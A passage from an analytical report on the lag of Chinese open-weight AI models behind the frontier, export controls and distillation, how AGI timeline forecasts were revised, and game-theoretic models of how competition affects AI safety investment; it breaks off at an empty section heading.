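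Experts disagree about how much the lag depends on distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, a conclusion it has an interest in because its own models are being copied and it supports export controls. Just Security similarly concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but argues that losing them would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot that lack the data that companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have.

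Open-weight models can also replace closed ones in generating training data for other models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this to become more common as open-weight models improve. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of the American company Thinking Machines, which used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling could gain some of Claude's abilities without Thinking Machines using Claude.

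American companies' attempts to block distillation provide a better test of its importance than counting exchanges. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its development and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came out in November, only 64 days behind on Raschka's index, but Moonshot may have collected its training data before the safeguards. The evidence so far suggests that blocking distillation delays some developers, but it doesn't show that distillation explains most of their progress.

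### Why companies release the weights

Chip shortages gave Chinese developers a practical reason to publish their models. After launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted that its own service was very slow. As Mint explains, publishing the weights let other companies run the model for customers, including foreign hosts that could buy Nvidia chips freely. Moonshot could therefore gain users it couldn't serve itself.

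A company also gives up less by releasing weights when customers can already buy a better closed model elsewhere. American developers who want a strong model they can modify or learn from often have few options, because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit training rival models on their outputs. According to Sequoia, Western companies increasingly build on Chinese models as a result.

These reasons weaken as a company's models and computing supply improve. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through a programming interface, as it did with Qwen3-Max, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Meta's 2026 flagship is also closed. A company that releases a good open-weight model in one generation may therefore not release one in the next.

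### Did export controls fail?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2024, Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024) relayed a prediction that the gap between the two countries was "poised to widen" as the chip limits took hold. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek's R1 cut the lag to just over a month. People variously concluded that the controls had failed, that they hadn't yet taken effect, or that they had forced Chinese companies to become more efficient.

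The export controls on chips failed to stop Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier. Buyers also found ways around the controls. Mint reported in the summer of 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April.

But the export controls' failure may have been temporary. The first version of the rules still allowed the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, and other companies had stockpiles or rented chips abroad. The controls had a clearer effect when those options didn't help. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. The chip shortage also limited companies' ability to run finished models, which affected Moonshot's customers.

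The claim that scarce compute forced laboratories to become more efficient is harder to assess. V3 beat Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the compute. At the sixfold annual efficiency gain Ho and colleagues estimate, the five months between the two models would explain only a twofold saving. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had also matched Llama with relatively little compute, so Llama was probably inefficient. Epoch AI doubts that scarcity makes laboratories more inventive. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

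American policy also kept changing. In July 2025 the White House again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the more powerful H200 and began to consider applications case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In May, BIS (2026) stressed in guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Because the rules kept changing and chips could be rented abroad, the period since 2022 didn't properly test strict controls. The evidence therefore best fits the view that the controls hadn't yet taken full effect.

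### Rented chips and late releases

A stricter test began on 19 November 2026, when BIS extended the controls to remote access. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide each case separately, so the rule is not an outright ban.

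The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on a larger number of similarly fast chips. With only 750 H100s, that run would have taken about five months, and a run as large as Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 would take about eight years. A company below the threshold can still do useful experiments, but it can't train a competitive flagship model.

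Reuters, in The Business Times, reported delays at two companies, citing unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually has six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 or more if it loses all of its overseas computing. One source expected Kimi K4 to be released around the middle of 2027.

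The new rule can't have caused all of this, because GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule took effect. A source partly blamed that delay on safeguards against distillation. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. The forecast for Kimi K4 is one person's estimate and assumes the worst case.

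The effects will differ between companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. By the specifications in Tom's Hardware, it would take roughly 18 to 25 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the peak low-precision speed of one Nvidia Rubin. China would have to make up the difference with far more chips, more electricity and software to keep the chips working together.

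### A stable lag or a growing one

Some forecasters expect open-weight models to stay a few months behind the frontier, as they have since mid-2024. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla of three to six months. Others expect the lag to grow. The same article says it could reach nine months, but names no forecaster for that figure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term.

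The formula above shows what each forecast assumes about chips. Suppose an open-weight developer starts six months behind and the leader's training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. The lag after one year depends on how fast the follower's compute grows:

| Growth of the follower's compute | Lag after a year, c = 6 | Lag after a year, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
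| 2-fold | 9 months | 8 months |
| none | 11 to 12 months | 10 months |

The lag stays stable only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Better algorithms alone aren't enough, because the leader can use them too. For a Chinese developer, that much growth would probably require generous licences, successful smuggling or very rapid progress with Huawei. If the developer's compute only doubled, that would be enough to produce a nine-month lag.

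Reuters points out that the restrictions also threaten Chinese companies' ability to build competitive models at much lower cost. Without distillation, they have to produce or buy more training data, and without cheap rented chips, each experiment costs more. Alibaba, which has other businesses to draw on, can cover these costs more easily than Moonshot can. The stable forecast therefore also depends on investors continuing to fund independent developers, or on larger companies taking over the lead in open-weight models.

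The lag could change if companies become more or less willing to release weights, even if their ability to build models stays the same. If Alibaba's best model is closed, China may keep up with the American frontier while open-weight models fall behind. Longer gaps between releases can also increase the lag. Lengthening Moonshot's interval from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag if nobody else released a better model in between, though other companies probably would. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model from December 2026, was just under six months behind at release on Raschka's index, and the new chip rule doesn't restrict Amazon's own computing.

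The lag seems more likely to reach about nine months at some point in 2027 than to stay stable, mainly because Chinese developers would have to expand their computing several-fold to keep up, in the same year that they lose easy access to rented chips. A lag of more than a year looks unlikely while American companies also publish strong models. Chan judges the longer run by how well Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips perform. If one of them trailed the frontier by six months or less, the case for a growing lag would be much weaker.

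## How forecasters revised their dates

Many forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later during 2025, while models were improving quickly, then moved them earlier again in early 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 15 individuals and groups, using a rough common milestone of AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community on the forecasting website Metaculus all moved their dates later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

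The direction of the revisions is more reliable than their size, because the comparison rounds the forecasts to four dates and some of its uncertainty ranges are guesses, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) explains. The 15 judgements are also not independent, since forecasters read each other's work and Kokotajlo openly defers in part to Lifland.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move his forecast earlier, which it did. In principle, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month already has a reason to move it today.

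### AI 2027 and its authors

The best-documented revisions are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its coding, then its research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was a year later and Lifland's was 2031.

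The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's median dates for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older forecasts used looser definitions. The last row subtracts the year-and-a-half shift they reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
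|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast date moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. He says he had underestimated progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, and had assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines. Kokotajlo made his largest revision in 2020, when he moved his date from about 2050 to 2030. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier, but by less than they had pushed them back in 2025, so after a year of fast progress their dates were still later than when they published the scenario.

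Several newspapers overstated the 2025 delay by comparing the scenario's year, 2027, with the authors' new medians or with the output of a new model. But 2027 was roughly the authors' most likely single year, which usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 8% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 7% to 2030, and the remaining 49% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030.

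### New data and new assumptions

The group's other main milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI 2027* used a harder version, the superhuman coder, which has to match what a company's coders could do if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

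In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year difference:

| What changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years |
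| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only the first row clearly comes from new measurements, and it is about an eighth of the total. The largest row comes from correcting errors in the old model. That model assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, progress would stay twice as fast forever, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

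Lifland's own forecast moved much less than his model's output, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the somewhat easier automated coder. He had already added time to the old model's result in case it contained unnoticed mistakes. That was a good decision, and a reason to give more weight to a forecaster's overall view than to a model's output.

The assumption about how time horizons grow matters nearly as much. In Kokotajlo's version of the new model, each doubling comes faster than the last, which put the arrival of the automated coder at around 2029. If the doubling time stays constant and his other assumptions don't change, the date is 2034. A constant doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace, gives 2030.

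In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved it from early 2032 to mid-2030. Behind Kokotajlo's move were a faster doubling time (4 months instead of 5.5), mostly from new measurements, and a lower required 80% horizon (one year instead of three). At a constant doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, the effects are:

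| Required horizon | 5.5-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (6,000 working hours) | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year (2,000 working hours) | 59 months | 43 months |

Depending on which change is counted first, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months and the lower requirement by 6 to 9. On this rough calculation, two-thirds to three-quarters of the revision came from the data on doubling time. Lifland's revision also suggests that the data mattered more, since he moved his date at least as far and Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no change in his requirement.

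By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. The same calculation from mid-August 2026 gives very different dates for other plausible inputs:

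| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and his group inferred the 3.5 months from how those surveys changed over time, after correcting for one unusually strong model. The date therefore still shifts by up to three years depending on how much one trusts employees' reports of their own speed.

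The AI Futures Project became slightly more confident because uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The group's dates moved only slightly in August and more late in the year, after METR's study of Anthropic. All of its forecasters then said they expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

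### Metaculus, expert panels and surveys

Larger groups give much later dates, partly because they answer different questions. AI Impacts, a research project, asks machine-learning researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. The first is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second when they could do so for every occupation.

| Who forecast | Milestone | When | Median |
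|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| | every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| | every occupation | 2022 | 2164 |
| | every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus | weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| | first general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (same institute) | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |

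The researchers' dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year, after ChatGPT came out. But both surveys predate reasoning models, so they can't show how the progress of 2024 and 2025 affected this group. The 69-year difference between the two 2023 answers is also hard to take at face value, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Answers in the survey also differed greatly depending on whether respondents had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. Many respondents had probably not thought much about the question before.

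Metaculus's two dates come from its list of questions for July 2026. The first question, on "weakly general AI", requires one system to pass a short Turing test, solve 90% of a set of pronoun puzzles, reach the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second, harder question adds a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, difficult programming and knowledge tests, and a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions. Faster progress in coding does little to improve a robot's dexterity, so a forecaster can reasonably move the first date without moving the second.

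The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions. FRI counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% probability that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The 2050 median is conditional on that agreement.

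Without the condition, the date is later. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. That is about seven years later than the claim "experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests, although combining medians doesn't give any one person's exact view.

The institute has not published an earlier answer to the same AGI question, but it repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists rated the impact on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within a point of their first answer.

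### How forecasts of benchmarks turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

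Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress on a mathematics test, a general-knowledge test and a test of reading long texts. Their biggest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems for a gold medal in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of about 2%, and the experts about 9%. The experts were less wrong, but one result isn't enough evidence that they are generally better at forecasting AI.

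The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same kind of mistake with more recent information. Its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected, though the problems change every quarter and later sets may be harder.

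In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Eighteen days later METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, according to a second-hand report. If that is correct, its 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 10 hours, which would put all three medians too low.

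The experts' longer forecast, an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, was stranger. Their expected rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026 implies a doubling every seven months, close to METR's original trend, but reaching eight hours by mid-2030 would then imply a doubling every 34 months. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR would still be measuring by then. It seems at least as likely that many of them extrapolated the trend for a few months and then relied on a general sense that such progress takes years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling every 15 months, also slower than any trend in METR's data.

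One group did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter on AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
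| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Within the group, people with later dates did just as well or slightly better, so the group's success doesn't by itself support short timelines. Everyone in the group was forecasting only a year ahead and could see recent scores, whereas the tournament's participants had to forecast almost three years ahead, starting before ChatGPT's release.

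Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The starting figure for the forecasts was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion, far below the actual revenue.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* made specific predictions, so its authors could grade it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace:

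| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench scores had started at 72%, so they rose by about a fifth of the expected amount. The result for time horizons depends on which version of the scenario is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory consistent with the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also scored badly, though mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the early-2025 speedup. Second Thoughts published a reply pointing out that this revision was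 more about the starting level than the rate.

The headline figure of 65% depends on the averaging method. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The forecasters averaged by category to keep that topic from dominating the result, which seems fair, though they were still assessing their own predictions. In August 2026 they raised the estimate to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario's events for mid-2026 fared worse, since China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as predicted.

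Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in a 2021 post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists errors in both directions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he forecast, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

Bolder claims about the overall pace of progress did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several from 2024, and none of the events they predicted happened in 2025. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that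 could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 was still unresolved at the end of 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected it to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. The essay predicted that by early 2027 AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering at leading companies and usually complete a day-long engineering task alone. METR's findings suggest that AI reached both levels during 2026, at least on well-specified work. The essay was therefore a little too cautious about these intermediate steps, though it may still be right about AGI.

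Forecasts of test scores were usually too low, with SWE-bench the main exception, while forecasts of public concern and of the arrival of AGI were too high. Forecasts of revenue, which is as direct a measure of adoption as any, were also too low. Even people who expected transformative AI within a few years underestimated revenue by half.

### Why the same evidence moved people differently

Forecasters who saw the same results were often predicting different events. Someone forecasting when the automated coder would arrive could apply METR's new data almost directly. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel had to consider every office profession, the cost of running the system, and when most of their fellow panellists would agree that it qualified. Panellists and readers can also misunderstand such a question. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised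 its first report after a critic showed that the report had misdescribed a question about what the panel itself would later conclude.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development. Since then, all their dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A long pause in training would therefore not count against their forecasts, and anyone who wants to know when the technology will actually arrive has to allow for delays.

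Forecasters also differ in how much probability they give to very long delays. In December 2025, Lifland's range for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th. Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Brendan Halstead, who joined their forecasts in August 2026, lowered his model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident.

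A simple example shows how this affects revisions. Suppose there are two possibilities, a fast world with an 80% chance of AGI by 2032 and a slow one with a 10% chance. A year of rapid progress then comes in that was three times as likely in the fast world:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fast world, before | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of the fast world, after | 88% | 43% |
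| Chance of AGI by 2032, before | 59% | 24% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032, after | 71% | 40% |

Both respond correctly to the same evidence. B's probability rises by more, but B's median is still later than 2032, so readers of a headline about medians could think that B had ignored a year of progress.

The evidence is also open to interpretation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo knew that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024, but he attributed this to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. He thought they could not keep that up for long, and that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April 2026 the fast trend had continued through three more models, and he revised his dates.

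Some of the variation in forecasts is noise in people's judgement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Commenting on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views weren't very stable when he thought about them more.

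The deepest disagreement may be over how far to trust benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high scores would mean than about how quickly scores will rise. RE-Bench, for example, tests models on clean research problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A forecaster who doubts that success on such problems leads to success in real research has little reason to change a date after another RE-Bench record, but would find revenue harder to dismiss.

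## Whether closer competition weakens safety practice

A company that spends another month testing a model before release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, lists this among the reasons markets may produce too little safety. Much of the harm from a dangerous model also falls on people who never bought it, so a company that skips a test saves the full cost of the test but bears only part of the added risk.

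If this is right, safety practice should have weakened as the gap between the leading companies narrowed in 2024 and 2025. Most of the pressure should have come from other closed models, which usually trailed the leader by less than open-weight models did.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so lowering s helps a team as much as raising c by the same amount. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, whatever precautions the other teams took.

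A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7. That would give it an expected payoff of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. The leader has to lower its safety level until overtaking no longer raises the follower's expected payoff. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff of at most 0.3. Losing would also give it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The leader can therefore stop at 0.6, which leaves a 40%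 risk of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then:

| Gap in capability | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

So a closer race is more dangerous when everyone knows how close it is. Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know less. The next table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and gives the average risk:

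| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take more risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 80% even if nobody knows anyone's capability.

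Much of the model's conclusion follows from its assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that only one team wins, and that the race happens once. But AI companies release models every few months, share the market, and can lose customers when a product causes problems.

### When closeness or information helps

Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are close compete harder, but a state that learns it is far behind may give up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only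 if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

Knowing what rivals are doing is different from knowing how capable they are. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that each decide when to stop developing. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far competition can push them. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too.

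In this model, faster detection can make an early stop harder to sustain when the firms have only moderate trust in each other. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. This problem goes away once detection is fast enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

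Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both do better by slowing down once that risk exceeds 5%. But a leader also takes profits from its rival, so each firm may still want to pull ahead, and the risk may need to be higher than 5% for restraint to last. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

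In this model, two evenly matched firms can restrain each other, but a firm that is behind races to catch up. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which their general appetite for risk did not fully explain. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies, but the result suggests looking at the followers as well as the leader.

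In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the harm from racing between AI laboratories. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and continue until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gets the full commercial benefit of going faster but considers only its own share of the risk.

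| | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with a quarter of computing power spent on safety | not given | 54% |
| One speed rule for all three | 69 months | 4% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that laboratories choose that speed. The common rule would almost halt capability research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, stretching 18 months to 69 means cutting the share of computing power spent on that research from 50% to about 0.06%.

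In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, but complete openness removes the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk that its own research added. Real open-weight releases are far less open than this, since they usually come months after the closed frontier and their developers keep some research private. Gan also notes that published findings reach foreign rivals. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that today's open-weight models make the race safer.

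Competition can also raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to several competing firms. When those firms compete on safety, they invest more in it, but stronger competition in general cuts the profits that pay for the investment. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether competition raises or lowers safety spending, and what companies did when rivals caught up is better evidence.

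### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

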